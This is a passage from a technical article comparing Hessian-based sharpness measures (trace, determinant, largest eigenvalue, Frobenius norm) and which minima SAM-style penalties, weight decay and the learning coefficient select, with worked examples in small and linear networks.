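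Their difficulty with sampling matters for any penalty on the determinant. They measured the distance r from the trained weights to the edge of the region along random directions and averaged r^d. This estimate is correct on average, but almost all of the average comes from directions too rare to sample in practice. For a random unit vector v in a large network, vᵀHv is usually close to the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues, tr(H)/d, whereas the volume depends on their geometric mean, (det H)^(1/d). If half of 1,000 eigenvalues are 100 and half are 0.01, the two means are about 50 and 1, and a typical draw underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹.

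Scherlis and Belrose stretched their random vectors along directions of low curvature to find the long directions more often. If the region were an exact ellipsoid, stretching by H^(−1/2) would give the right volume from every draw. In a network with 4,810 weights, a slightly modified version of this stretch gave almost the same estimates as no stretching. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian worked much better. They found this surprising and suggest that the locally flattest directions may not quite align with the longest ones. If so, the region is not the ellipsoid that the Hessian describes, and the determinant could give a poor estimate of its volume.

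### A determinant measure trained through the trace

Jia and Su proposed ranking minima by the log-determinant of the Fisher information. For a classifier, this matrix is the average outer product of the gradient of the log predicted probability with itself, and at a perfect fit it equals the loss Hessian. (They assume label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, so that a perfect fit is possible.)

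They also prove a PAC-Bayes bound. Take a neighbourhood of fixed volume V around a minimum with loss L₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test loss near the minimum exceeds the average training loss by at most

2√[(2L₀ + 2K + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)], where K ≈ (d/4πe) V^(2/d) (det H)^(1/d).

By the ellipsoid formula, K is very nearly the height the loss reaches at the edge of the neighbourhood. A small geometric mean of the eigenvalues keeps the loss at that edge low.

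The bound assumes an isolated minimum, with no zero eigenvalues. A network with more weights than constraints from its training examples violates this assumption, because it has flat directions whatever its architecture. Jia and Su argue that skip connections and normalisation layers remove the usual causes of flat directions, such as dead or duplicate units, but they treat the matrix as singular in their own approximation. For this approximation, they draw small batches of examples, form the matrix of dot products between the examples' gradients in each batch, and average the log-determinants. Each determinant is small when the gradients are short or nearly parallel. In a ResNet-20, the average tracked test error as they varied the number of random labels, the data augmentation and the batch size.

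For training, however, they switched to the trace because, they write, minimising the product directly "pays too much attention to the smallest eigenvalues" and can easily drive them to zero. The trace divided by the number of eigenvalues is never smaller than their geometric mean, so lowering the trace lowers an upper bound on the determinant. They approximated the trace with the squared gradient lengths of eight sub-batches, so they were actually training with a gradient penalty. It lowered the determinant measure from −689.6 to −748.7 in a wide residual network and from −850.3 to −886.2 in a DenseNet. Their work therefore supports the determinant more as a measure than as a penalty.

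### The Gaussian integral behind Det-SAM

Tahmasebi and colleagues aimed at the determinant itself, partly because certain rescalings of the weights leave it unchanged. Det-SAM uses the identity

∫ exp(−½vᵀHv) dv = (2π)^(d/2) / √(det H),

where the integral runs over the whole weight space. To derive it, rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of H. The integrand becomes a product with one factor per eigenvalue, and each factor integrates to √(2π/λᵢ). Dividing (2π)^d by the square of the integral gives the determinant, which explains the choices ψ(t) = e⁻ᵗ and φ(t) = (2π)^d/t² in the general recipe.

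The integral is also an average of the ellipsoid volumes over all thresholds ε, with weight e^(−ε), so Det-SAM and the volume argument start from the same quantity. If an eigenvalue is zero, its factor is the integral of 1 over an infinite line, so the whole integral diverges and φ gives 0, which is the correct determinant. A negative eigenvalue also makes the integral diverge, but then 0 can be wrong. For example, the saddle ½(x₁² − x₂²) has determinant −1.

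On a zero-loss manifold the correct answer is useless, because it is zero at every perfect fit. Near the manifold, the penalty can even do harm. Write p for the product ab in the two-weight network. The determinant is

4(1 − p)(3p − 1),

which is 0 at p = 1 and negative for every larger p. Minimising L + 0.01 det H moves p to about 1.045, so the network no longer fits its one example. Nor does the penalty choose between a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1, since it depends only on p.

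### Keeping only the non-zero eigenvalues

Penalising the pseudo-determinant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, has a sound geometric basis. The region of low loss forms a thin tube around the zero-loss manifold. A slice perpendicular to the manifold is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the pseudo-determinant. Once a Bayesian posterior has contracted around the manifold, its density along the manifold is proportional to the volume of this slice times the prior density. If the prior is locally flat, the posterior is therefore denser where the pseudo-determinant is smaller.

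But training almost never ends exactly on the manifold. In the two-weight network, the pseudo-determinant is 4 at a = b = 1. At a = b = 1.01, neither eigenvalue is zero, so the pseudo-determinant is their product, −0.17. A usable definition needs a cut-off below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, but the product then jumps whenever an eigenvalue crosses that cut-off. The universality theorem of Tahmasebi and colleagues does not cover the pseudo-determinant, because it applies only to continuous functions of the eigenvalues.

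### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

A smoother repair penalises

log det(H + cI) = log(λ₁ + c) + … + log(λ_d + c)

for some c above 0. MacKay's formula supplies the constant: since A = nH + I/s², c is 1/(ns²). With 50,000 examples and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.002.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to an eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ + c). This is about 1/λ for eigenvalues far above c, as under the log-determinant, and nearly constant for those far below c, as under the trace. In the three-weight example with eigenvalues t, 4/t² and 0, minimising the pseudo-determinant makes t grow without limit, but adding the constant gives a minimum at a finite t. The minimum is at t ≈ 6.4 for c = 0.1, t ≈ 2.65 for c = 1 and t ≈ 2.07 for c = 10. As c grows further, t approaches 2, the value that minimises the trace.

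So the choice of c determines which measure one penalises, and letting c shrink to zero does not avoid that choice. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) considers a prior of unlimited width, for which the log-determinant of the Fisher matrix is the only relevant term apart from an additive term that diverges. In the formula above, each zero eigenvalue contributes log c, which goes to minus infinity as c shrinks. These contributions cancel when comparing two minima with equally many zero eigenvalues. Otherwise, the minimum with more zeros has the lower penalty by a margin that grows without limit, whatever its other eigenvalues are.

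The recipe of Tahmasebi and colleagues already includes this fix. The last row of their list is the product of all (1 − σλᵢ), which equals det(H + cI) divided by c^d when σ = −1/c. The average used to compute it stays between 0 and 1 at any minimum, including one with zero eigenvalues, and is taken over Gaussian perturbations, which are easy to sample.

### Counting dimensions with the local learning coefficient

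Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with flat directions, asks how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the threshold does. Around a minimum, the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum behaves, for small ε, like

ε^κ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent κ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. For the loss x², the low-loss interval has half-width ε^(1/2), so κ = ½. For x⁴, the half-width is ε^(1/4), so κ = ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the second interval is 100 times as wide as the first. The second derivative of x⁴ at its minimum is 0, so any function of the Hessian there has the same value as it would for a completely flat direction, for which κ = 0.

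When every eigenvalue is positive, κ is d/2 however large or small the eigenvalues are. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that κ replaces d/2 in the Bayesian complexity penalty and is always smaller than d/2 when the minimisers form a curve or surface. On a smooth manifold with exactly r positive eigenvalues at each point, κ is r/2 everywhere, and

log volume ≈ (r/2) log ε − ½ log(pseudo-determinant) + constant.

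The coefficient therefore cannot be used to choose among the perfect fits on such a manifold. It includes only the leading term and leaves out the term that a determinant penalty would use.

In Watanabe's free energy formula, which *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) applies to sequence models, the complexity of a minimum adds κ log n to its free energy. With n = 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 in κ outweighs a factor of n², or 2.5 billion, in the pseudo-determinant. For a Bayesian with enough data, the determinant matters only when comparing minima with the same κ.

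The coefficient is also an awkward penalty. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that it is always a rational number, so it cannot change gradually as the weights move. It stays constant or jumps, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Practical estimators get round this by working at a finite scale: they sample weights near the minimum, with a Gaussian pull back towards it, and rescale the average rise in loss. For a quadratic loss the result is

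½ [λ₁/(λ₁ + c) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + c)],

where c depends on the strength of the pull. An eigenvalue far above c counts as ½ and one far below c counts as almost nothing, so the arbitrary constant has returned. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes a related point about the exact coefficient, which requires a choice of radius because a neighbourhood takes the smallest value of any point inside it.

Recent work mostly uses the coefficient as a measurement. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods by using them to estimate it in deep linear networks. *Patterning* (2026) instead makes it a target for interventions on training. Scherlis and Belrose note that sampling-based estimates need too many passes through the data to run at every training step. The volumes they estimated for Pythia 31M shrank with the threshold at a rate consistent with d/2, the rate expected if there were no flat directions.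 They attribute this to measuring changes in predictions instead of loss, or to the Gaussian prior. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is still an open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

### What Det-SAM's cube computes

Det-SAM avoids the divergent integral by drawing v uniformly from a cube, with each coordinate between −h and h. Tahmasebi and colleagues argue that this gives the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. The claim is easy to check when the eigenvectors lie along the weight axes. The average of exp(−½vᵀHv) is then a product of one factor per eigenvalue, and φ raises each factor to the power −2. An eigenvalue of zero contributes exactly 1. An eigenvalue far above 1/h² contributes 2h²λ/π, which is proportional to λ, so the claim holds if the cube is large enough.

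Their experiments used h = 0.01, for which 1/h² is 10,000. When all the eigenvalues are far below that, the exponential is nearly linear. Each coordinate of v has mean square h²/3, so to first order the average is

1 − h² tr(H)/6,

and raising it to the power −2 gives 1 + h² tr(H)/3. This is a trace penalty, and it does not depend on how the eigenvectors lie.

| Eigenvalue | Contribution with h = 0.01 | Trace approximation, 1 + h²λ/3 | Determinant approximation, 2h²λ/π |
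|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0033 | 1.0033 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 63.7 |

If the eigenvectors spread over many weights instead of lying along the axes, a cube acts much like a Gaussian with variance h²/3. Det-SAM's measure is then close to det(H + cI) with c = 3/h² = 30,000, apart from a constant factor. The largest eigenvalue in the 23.9-million-weight language model trained with AdamW was 10.6, and when c is so much larger than the eigenvalues, penalising this measure is nearly the same as penalising the trace.

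The paper's appendix gives ρ = 1.0 for Det-SAM, so the perturbations ρv fill the same small cube and the calculation stands. Using only one perturbation per step removes what little was left of the determinant. The update direction is then

∇L(w) + k e^(2c) [∇L(w + v) − ∇L(w)],

where c is now the rise in loss, L(w + v) − L(w), and k is a positive constant. The trace penalty's update has the same bracket without the factor e^(2c). At a minimum with a trace of 5,000, c averages about 0.083, which makes the factor about 1.18. This factor also errs in the wrong direction. It grows with the rise in loss, so it puts slightly more weight on steep directions, whereas a determinant penalty puts less. In the terms of Gong and Li's tilted objective, the exact identity corresponds to t = −1 and the one-sample update to t = 2.

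Tahmasebi and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm under Frob-SAM but do not report measuring the determinant under Det-SAM. The accuracies fit the calculation, since Det-SAM and the trace version differ by less than 0.1 percentage points on the three full datasets with clean labels. They differ by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, but the penalty weights chosen there were 0.01 for the determinant and 1 for the trace.

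The explicit-bias theorem does not support penalising the determinant either, since it covers the cube's measure but not the exact determinant. At h = 0.01 it therefore guarantees only a small trace, and it applies in the limit of small ρ, far from ρ = 1. A sharper proof could perhaps extend the theorem to the exact determinant at isolated minima, where exp(−½vᵀHv) decays in every direction, but not at a perfect fit with a zero eigenvalue, where the integral of this exponential diverges.

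In theory, a larger cube would restore the determinant's influence. Setting ρ = 0.01 and h = 1 moves the weights by exactly the same amounts but lowers the crossover from about 10,000 to about 1. But with a trace of 5,000, the scaled loss change would average about 833, and e^(−833) is too small to represent as a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Working with logarithms would avoid that problem, but rare directions would still dominate the average, as Scherlis and Belrose found. With Gaussian perturbations, c = 1 and 100 eigenvalues of 100, the variance of a single draw is about 10⁸⁵ times the square of the mean, so a reliable average would need more than 10⁸⁵ draws.

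Hutchinson's estimator is a more realistic option, because log det(H + cI) is the trace of the matrix logarithm of H + cI. A program can approximate that logarithm with a polynomial in H and apply the polynomial to a random vector through repeated Hessian-vector products. Each training step would need many such products, compared with Det-SAM's two gradients, but the penalty would act on the volume instead of the trace of H.

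## Which solutions each measure selects in a two-layer linear network

Perfect fits that compute the same function, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network, make the same predictions. A sharpness measure therefore affects what a network learns only if it selects between different functions.

A two-layer linear network is simple enough to test this with exact formulas. It multiplies its input by a d × d matrix W₁ and the result by a second d × d matrix W₂, so the function it computes is the product W₂W₁. If training aims at a target matrix V, the loss is

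L = ½‖W₂W₁ − V‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Many pairs fit perfectly, because replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible G.

The results depend on the singular values of V, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d ≥ 0. V maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The rank of V is the number of non-zero singular values. A low-rank matrix is simple in the sense that it can be specified with fewer numbers. For example, a 60 × 60 matrix has 3,600 entries, but one of rank 3 has only 351 degrees of freedom.

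### The eigenvalues at a perfect fit

Change W₂ by a small matrix U₂ and W₁ by U₁. To first order, the product changes by U₂W₁ + W₂U₁. At a perfect fit the loss Hessian H equals its Gauss-Newton part, so the curvature along this change is

vᵀHv = ‖U₂W₁ + W₂U₁‖².

Hence H = JᵀJ, where J is the linear map from weight changes to changes in the product. JᵀJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ, which is easier to analyse. It sends a d × d matrix X to

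W₂W₂ᵀX + XW₁ᵀW₁.

Let p be an eigenvector of W₂W₂ᵀ with eigenvalue aᵢ, and q an eigenvector of W₁ᵀW₁ with eigenvalue bⱼ. Then JJᵀ maps X = pqᵀ to (aᵢ + bⱼ)X. There are d² such matrices, all orthogonal to each other, so the sums aᵢ + bⱼ are all the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the squared singular values of W₂ and W₁.

If V is invertible, all d² sums are positive, and the other d² eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds the same number of non-zero eigenvalues for linear networks of any depth greater than one. It calls a formula for the largest eigenvalue at an arbitrary minimum intractable, but *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) later derived one. The calculation here assumes that all input directions are alike, which is not true of real data. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends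 on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives the eigenvalues for linear networks of any width and depth on general datasets. It also finds that in classification with squared error, sharpness depends directly on the share of examples in the most common class.

### The measures agree on how to split a given matrix

Summing, squaring and multiplying the aᵢ + bⱼ gives the sharpness measures for any perfect fit:

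- The trace is d(Σaᵢ + Σbⱼ).
- The squared Frobenius norm is dΣaᵢ² + dΣbⱼ² + 2(Σaᵢ)(Σbⱼ).
- The largest eigenvalue is a₁ + b₁.
- The pseudo-determinant is the product of all aᵢ + bⱼ, if V is invertible.

A factorisation is balanced if W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, in which case aᵢ = bᵢ = sᵢ. Standard inequalities for the singular values of a product show that no other factorisation of an invertible V has a lower value on any of the four measures. Their minimum values are therefore:

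- The trace is 2dΣsᵢ. The sum Σsᵢ is called the nuclear norm of V.
- The squared Frobenius norm is 2dΣsᵢ² + 2(Σsᵢ)².
- The largest eigenvalue is 2s₁.
- The pseudo-determinant is the product of sᵢ + sⱼ over all i and j.

The largest eigenvalue is a less strict measure than the others because it constrains only the top singular values. If V is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the balanced factorisation has a largest eigenvalue of 8 and a trace of 20. A factorisation in which W₂ has diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 and W₁ has 2 and 2 has the same largest eigenvalue but a trace of 24.5.

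### They disagree on which matrix is flattest

Suppose the choice is between different 2 × 2 matrices, each in its balanced factorisation:

| Singular values of V | Eigenvalues | Trace | Squared Frobenius norm | Largest eigenvalue | Pseudo-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 144 | 6 | 1,296 |
| 5 and 0.5 | 10, 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 22 | 161.5 | 10 | 302.5 |
| 7 and 0.1 | 14, 7.1, 7.1, 0.2 | 28.4 | 296.9 | 14 | 141.1 |

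The trace and the pseudo-determinant are lower for the second matrix, which is closer to rank one, than for the first, while the Frobenius norm and the largest eigenvalue are lower for the first. The third matrix is the largest of the three and has the highest trace, but it has the lowest pseudo-determinant because its second singular value is tiny.

The differences between the measures grow with d. Suppose two d × d matrices have the same Σsᵢ², but one has rank one and the other has d equal singular values. The trace of the Hessian is √d times as large for the second matrix, so for d = 100 penalizing it favours rank one by a factor of 10. Penalizing the Frobenius norm of the Hessian also favours rank one, but only by a factor of about 1.4, because the first term of its square, 2dΣsᵢ², is the same for both matrices. The largest eigenvalue is 10 times as large for the rank-one matrix, so penalizing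 it favours equal singular values.

If k singular values shrink in proportion to a small number ε, the pseudo-determinant shrinks in proportion to ε^(k²). This holds only while those singular values stay above zero.

Every entry of V appears in the loss, so all perfect fits have the same product and make the same predictions. This ranking wrongly assumes that their products can differ. A sharpness measure can affect which function is learned only when the training data leave part of V undetermined, and in that case the Hessian is also different.

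### One missing entry

The smallest case with a real choice is a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, all equal to 1, and an unknown entry x in the lower right corner. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the known entries. The network has eight weights and the Hessian has three non-zero eigenvalues. Minimising each measure over all perfect fits, which means over x and the factorisation together, gives the following:

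| Measure | Selected x | Value there | Lowest value with x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Pseudo-determinant | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | about 0.77 | 3.986 | 4 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −1 | 2.83 | 3.41 |

The proof for the trace is short. Let u and u′ be the rows of W₂, and v and v′ the columns of W₁. The known entries require u·v = u·v′ = u′·v = 1, and the missing entry is u′·v′. The trace is

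2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖² + ‖u′‖² + ‖v′‖².

Since the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, this sum is at least 6, and it equals 6 only if all four vectors are the same vector of length 1, in which case the missing entry is 1. For the pseudo-determinant, the same reasoning applies to the lower bound ‖u‖²‖v‖²(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖u′‖² + ‖v′‖²), which is at least 4. The other two selections come from minimising over the factorisation directly, numerically for the Frobenius norm.

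With x = 1 the matrix has rank one. With x = −1 it has two equal singular values of √2, which is as far from rank one as a 2 × 2 matrix can be. The measures therefore select different functions. The Frobenius norm selects an intermediate value, x = 0.77, but it is only very slightly lower there than at x = 1.

None of this shows that 1 is the correct entry. If the true entry were −1, only penalizing the largest eigenvalue would recover it. A preference for low rank helps only when the true matrix has low rank, and the recovery theorems for the trace assume that it does.

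### Recovering a low-rank matrix with the trace

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, studied the general version of this problem. An unknown matrix M* has rank r, and the training data consist of m measurements ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩. Each measurement multiplies the entries of M* by the matching entries of a known matrix Aᵢ and adds up the results. Measuring a single entry is the special case in which Aᵢ has one non-zero entry. The network is a product of two matrices that may be much wider than r, and a flat solution is a perfect fit with the smallest trace. (For matrices that are not square, they weight the two layers' contributions to the trace to allow for their different sizes.)

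When every entry is known, the flat solutions are provably the same as the balanced solutions and the solutions with the smallest total squared weights. With partial measurements, these three sets no longer coincide. The trace then corresponds to the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where X is the product of the layers and D₁ and D₂ are matrices that depend on how heavily the measurements cover each row and column. In the example with one missing entry, the first row and first column get more weight because each contains two known entries, compared with one each in the second row and column.

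Minimising the ordinary nuclear norm is the standard way to recover a low-rank matrix, so the proof has to show that D₁ and D₂ do no harm. If the entries of each Aᵢ are independent Gaussians, both are close to multiples of the identity. Flat solutions then equal M* exactly, with high probability, once m exceeds a constant times r times the longer side of the matrix. Nuclear-norm minimisation needs the same order of measurements. Ding and colleagues also prove exact recovery for three other problems:

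- Each Aᵢ is the product of two random Gaussian vectors.
- A few entries of a fully observed matrix are corrupted.
- The data come from a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs.

The third result is about a genuinely non-linear network, although squaring units turn its training into another low-rank matrix problem.

Their theorem is weaker for matrix completion, where each entry is known with probability p. It guarantees only a small relative error, and in a large matrix it requires p to be at least of the order of √(r log d₁ / d₂), where d₁ is the longer side and d₂ the shorter. Nuclear-norm minimisation recovers the matrix exactly from fewer entries. In experiments with rank-2 matrices, however, flat solutions recovered the matrix exactly almost as often as nuclear-norm minimisation did, including in matrix completion. These experiments computed the flat solutions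 by solving a convex problem, so they test the trace as a criterion but not whether training would reach its minimum. In the 2024 journal version, Ding and colleagues add that a perfect fit whose trace is only nearly minimal would recover the matrix approximately.

### The nuclear-norm theorem at every depth

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the link with the nuclear norm to linear networks with any number of layers N above one. They assume that no layer is too narrow for the network to produce every matrix of the required size, and that the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property. For rank k and tolerance δ, this property requires

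(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ average of ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²

for every matrix X of rank at most k. The measurements therefore preserve the size of every low-rank matrix to within a fraction δ, so no such matrix can be nearly invisible to them. Measuring single entries violates this, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unmeasured gives zero every time. Gaussian measurements satisfy it with high probability once their number exceeds a constant times k(d₀ + d_N), where d₀ and d_N are the input and output dimensions and the constant depends on δ.

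If the property holds for k = 1, the smallest trace among all weights with product M is within a factor of 1 ± δ of

N(d₀d_N)^(1/N) × (nuclear norm of M)^(2 − 2/N),

apart from a constant that depends on how the loss is scaled. For two square layers this is 2d times the nuclear norm, as in the calculation above. The exponent rises towards 2 with depth, but a power of the nuclear norm is smallest wherever the nuclear norm is. The perfect fit with the smallest trace therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible, at every depth.

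The proof has four steps:

1. At a perfect fit, the trace is proportional to the average squared length of the gradients of the measurements. The gradient for layer j is Aᵢ multiplied on one side by the layers before j and on the other by the layers after j.
2. Each entry of this gradient is a measurement of a rank-one matrix. The restricted isometry property therefore allows the average for layer j to be replaced by the squared size of the product of the earlier layers times that of the later ones, with an error of at most a fraction δ.
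3. The sum of these N terms is at least N times their geometric mean. Regrouping the factors of the geometric mean gives one pair for each place where the network can be cut in two. The size of the front part times the size of the back part is never less than the nuclear norm of the whole product.
4. An explicit choice of weights makes all these inequalities equalities. The first and last layers carry the square roots of the singular values of M, and each middle layer multiplies all the directions that matter by the same number.

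The theorem implies a bound on test error. With Gaussian measurements, the expected squared error of the flattest fit on new measurements is at most of the order of

((d₀ + d_N)/n) × (nuclear norm of M*)² × log³n,

where n is the number of measurements. For comparison, Gatmiry and colleagues consider the perfect fit whose product matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries. With 600 measurements of a 60 × 60 matrix, its expected squared error is still 83 per cent of the squared size of M*. Gatmiry and colleagues estimate that the flattest fit needs fewer measurements by a factor of at least the order of the shorter side divided by the rank, ignoring logarithms.

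Their experiments used rank-3 matrices of that size, again with 600 Gaussian measurements, and networks with 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. They trained with label-noise SGD, which earlier theory had linked to a decreasing trace, and with ordinary small-batch SGD. Under label noise, the trace and the nuclear norm fell together. The nuclear norm reached the minimum found by a separate convex solver, and the test loss dropped sharply. Small-batch SGD ended with a much larger test loss. Its training loss occasionally spiked after falling as low as 10⁻¹², and each spike left the network with a smaller trace and better generalisation, which the researchers could not fully explain. The experiments support the link between trace and nuclear norm, but did not include an explicit trace penalty or compare the trace with another measure. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) uses an exactly solvable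 linear model to study whether SGD tends toward flat fits without added noise.

### When the trace stops favouring low rank

The preference for low rank depends on the architecture. Ding and colleagues studied a diagonal network, which multiplies N vectors entry by entry to produce a vector x. With suitable measurements, minimising the trace of the loss Hessian is close to minimising the sum of |xᵢ|^(2 − 2/N). For N = 2 this is the sum of the absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For large N it approaches the sum of squares, which does not favour such vectors. In their tests with vectors of length 1,000, recovery was exact for N = 2 and became much worse as N increased to 10.

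This is compatible with the theorem for deep matrix networks, which holds at every depth, because full networks also have off-diagonal weights, as Gatmiry and colleagues explain. Even when these weights are zero, the loss curves as they change, and the trace includes that curvature. For example, suppose two matrices have singular values (3, 3) and (5, 0.5). With ten full layers, the trace depends on the sums of the singular values, 6 and 5.5, so it favours the second matrix. With ten diagonal layers, it depends on the sums of their 1.8th powers, about 14.4 and 18.4, so it favours the first.

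The result also depends on the measurements. With a single measurement, no restricted isometry property holds. If that measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries of a symmetric M, Gatmiry and colleagues' formula reduces to the sum of |σᵢ|^(2 − 2/N) over M's eigenvalues σᵢ, which again loses its bias toward low rank as depth increases.

### Theorems for the other measures

These recovery theorems cover only the trace. Ding and colleagues mention the largest eigenvalue as an alternative but do not analyse it. Gatmiry and colleagues' review of earlier theory includes a generalisation bound for fits that minimise the largest eigenvalue in two-layer diagonal networks, but no comparable result for the Frobenius norm or the determinant. Recovery theorems for these other measures may exist elsewhere, and the example with one missing entry suggests that one for the pseudo-determinant is plausible.

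For the Frobenius norm, a rough calculation suggests that partial measurements strengthen its preference for low rank. Take balanced weights in a two-layer network, chosen before drawing n Gaussian measurements, and scale the loss as half the average squared error. For large n, the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian then averages about

2dΣsᵢ² + (2 + 4d²/n)(Σsᵢ)².

With d = 60 and n = 600, the two coefficients are 120 and 26. The second, which multiplies the squared nuclear norm, is 13 times as large as it would be if every entry were known, when it would equal 2. This does not prove recovery, because the average applies only to weights chosen independently of the measurements, and the fit that minimises the norm depends on them.

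### What weight decay leaves to choose

In practice, training often includes weight decay, which also selects among perfect fits. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, first analyse a chain of N single weights with the loss

(m − w_N ⋯ w₁)² + (λ/N)(w₁² + … + w_N²),

where m is the target and λ the strength of weight decay. Except at two values of m, every global minimum has the same product, and all N weights have the same absolute value w. The minima therefore differ only in the signs of the weights. At a minimum with a non-zero product, N − 1 eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 4λ/N and the last equals

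2Nw^(2N − 2) + 4λ/N − 2λ.

Every sharpness measure that depends only on the eigenvalues therefore has the same value at all these minima. If λ is large enough to force the product to zero, the only minimum is the one where all the weights are zero.

For the two-weight network with m = 1 and λ = 0.1, the minima are a = b = 0.975 and a = b = −0.975, both with eigenvalues 3.8 and 0.2. The pair (10, 0.1) fits the example perfectly, but weight decay adds about 5 to its loss. Because the two minima have the same eigenvalues, a tiny sharpness penalty does not favor either one. A larger penalty could move the minima, as any extra term in the loss can.

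For matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove that the product is the same at every global minimum for almost every target. They give only a lower bound on the trace and leave open whether any minimum attains it. The result about equal sharpness still extends to matrices, by a symmetry argument. Weight decay balances all the layers, so two global minima with the same product differ only by rotations or reflections of the hidden layers. These preserve the loss, the weight penalty and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so all global minima with the same product are equally sharp by any of the measures. With partial measurements, several products might still tie, and a sharpness measure could then break the tie.

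With three or more layers, weight decay and a trace penalty select different weights even when the product of the weight matrices is fixed. Weight decay gives every layer the same singular values, whereas the trace penalty selects middle layers that stretch all the relevant directions equally. For three 2 × 2 layers whose product is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the smallest possible Hessian trace of the unpenalised loss is 40.7, and the weights selected by weight decay have a trace of 41.8.

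The two penalties also favour different products. Kamber and Parhi use the known result that weight decay in an N-layer linear network penalises the sum of sᵢ^(2/N). For two layers this sum is the nuclear norm, which the trace penalty also gives. In deeper networks, weight decay favours low rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does.

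## Which measure common optimisers reduce without being told to

The results on which solutions each measure selects in two-layer linear networks assume that the measure is minimised exactly. In practice, an update rule may lower a different measure from the one in the objective. SAM is the best-studied example. Its derivation starts from one loss, approximates it with a second, and then drops part of the second loss's gradient to save computation.

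### Three perturbed losses

Wen and colleagues compare three losses that all look a distance ρ away from the weights w:

- The worst-direction loss is the largest loss within distance ρ. This is SAM's stated objective.
- The ascent-direction loss is the loss at w + ρĝ, where ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1. This is SAM's cheaper approximation.
- The average-direction loss is the mean over random directions. It appears in the generalisation proof of Foret and colleagues.

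Among perfect fits, the worst-direction loss favours those whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is lowest, and the average-direction loss favours those whose Hessian trace is lowest. The ascent-direction loss favours those whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest, but that eigenvalue hardly measures flatness.

To see why, expand the rise in loss at w + ρĝ:

ρ‖∇L‖ + ½ρ²ĝᵀHĝ.

Close to a perfect fit, the first term is negligible and the second depends on the direction from which the weights approach. If they approach along the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, the gradient also points along that eigenvector, and the rise is only ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. An accurate optimiser would approach every perfect fit this way, and would therefore move towards fits where that eigenvalue is smaller. In the three-weight example with eigenvalues t and 4/t², it would push t towards infinity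 or zero, since either makes one eigenvalue approach zero while the other grows without limit.

### How full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue

SAM does not minimise the ascent-direction loss, because its update, w − η∇L(w + ρĝ), ignores the fact that ĝ changes with w. Wen and colleagues prove that full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue instead, as the original objective would. The mechanism has three stages:

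1. The weights follow ordinary gradient descent until they are within a distance of order ηρ of the zero-loss manifold. This takes about ln(1/ρ)/η steps.
2. The weights cannot settle there. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖∇L‖. As the gradient shrinks, the last term grows until the weights overshoot the minimum. The overshoot is strongest where λ is largest, so movement along the top eigenvector survives and the rest dies out. The weights end up bouncing from side to side at a distance of ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and the gradient points along the top eigenvector.
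3. The gradient at w + ρĝ is approximately ∇L + ρHĝ + ½ρ²∇(ĝᵀHĝ), with ĝ held fixed in the last term. The first two terms push the weights across the manifold. Only the last has a noticeable part along it. Once ĝ is the top eigenvector, ĝᵀHĝ is λ₁, so the weights drift along the manifold towards smaller λ₁.

In one example, training on the three-weight loss starts at t = 2, where the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01. The weight x alternates between about 0.0011 and −0.0011, and each step multiplies y by 0.45, so y soon becomes negligible. Each step also lowers t by about six millionths. After about 66,000 steps, t reaches 1.6, close to the value of 1.59 that minimises the largest eigenvalue, and the trace has risen from its minimum at t = 2.

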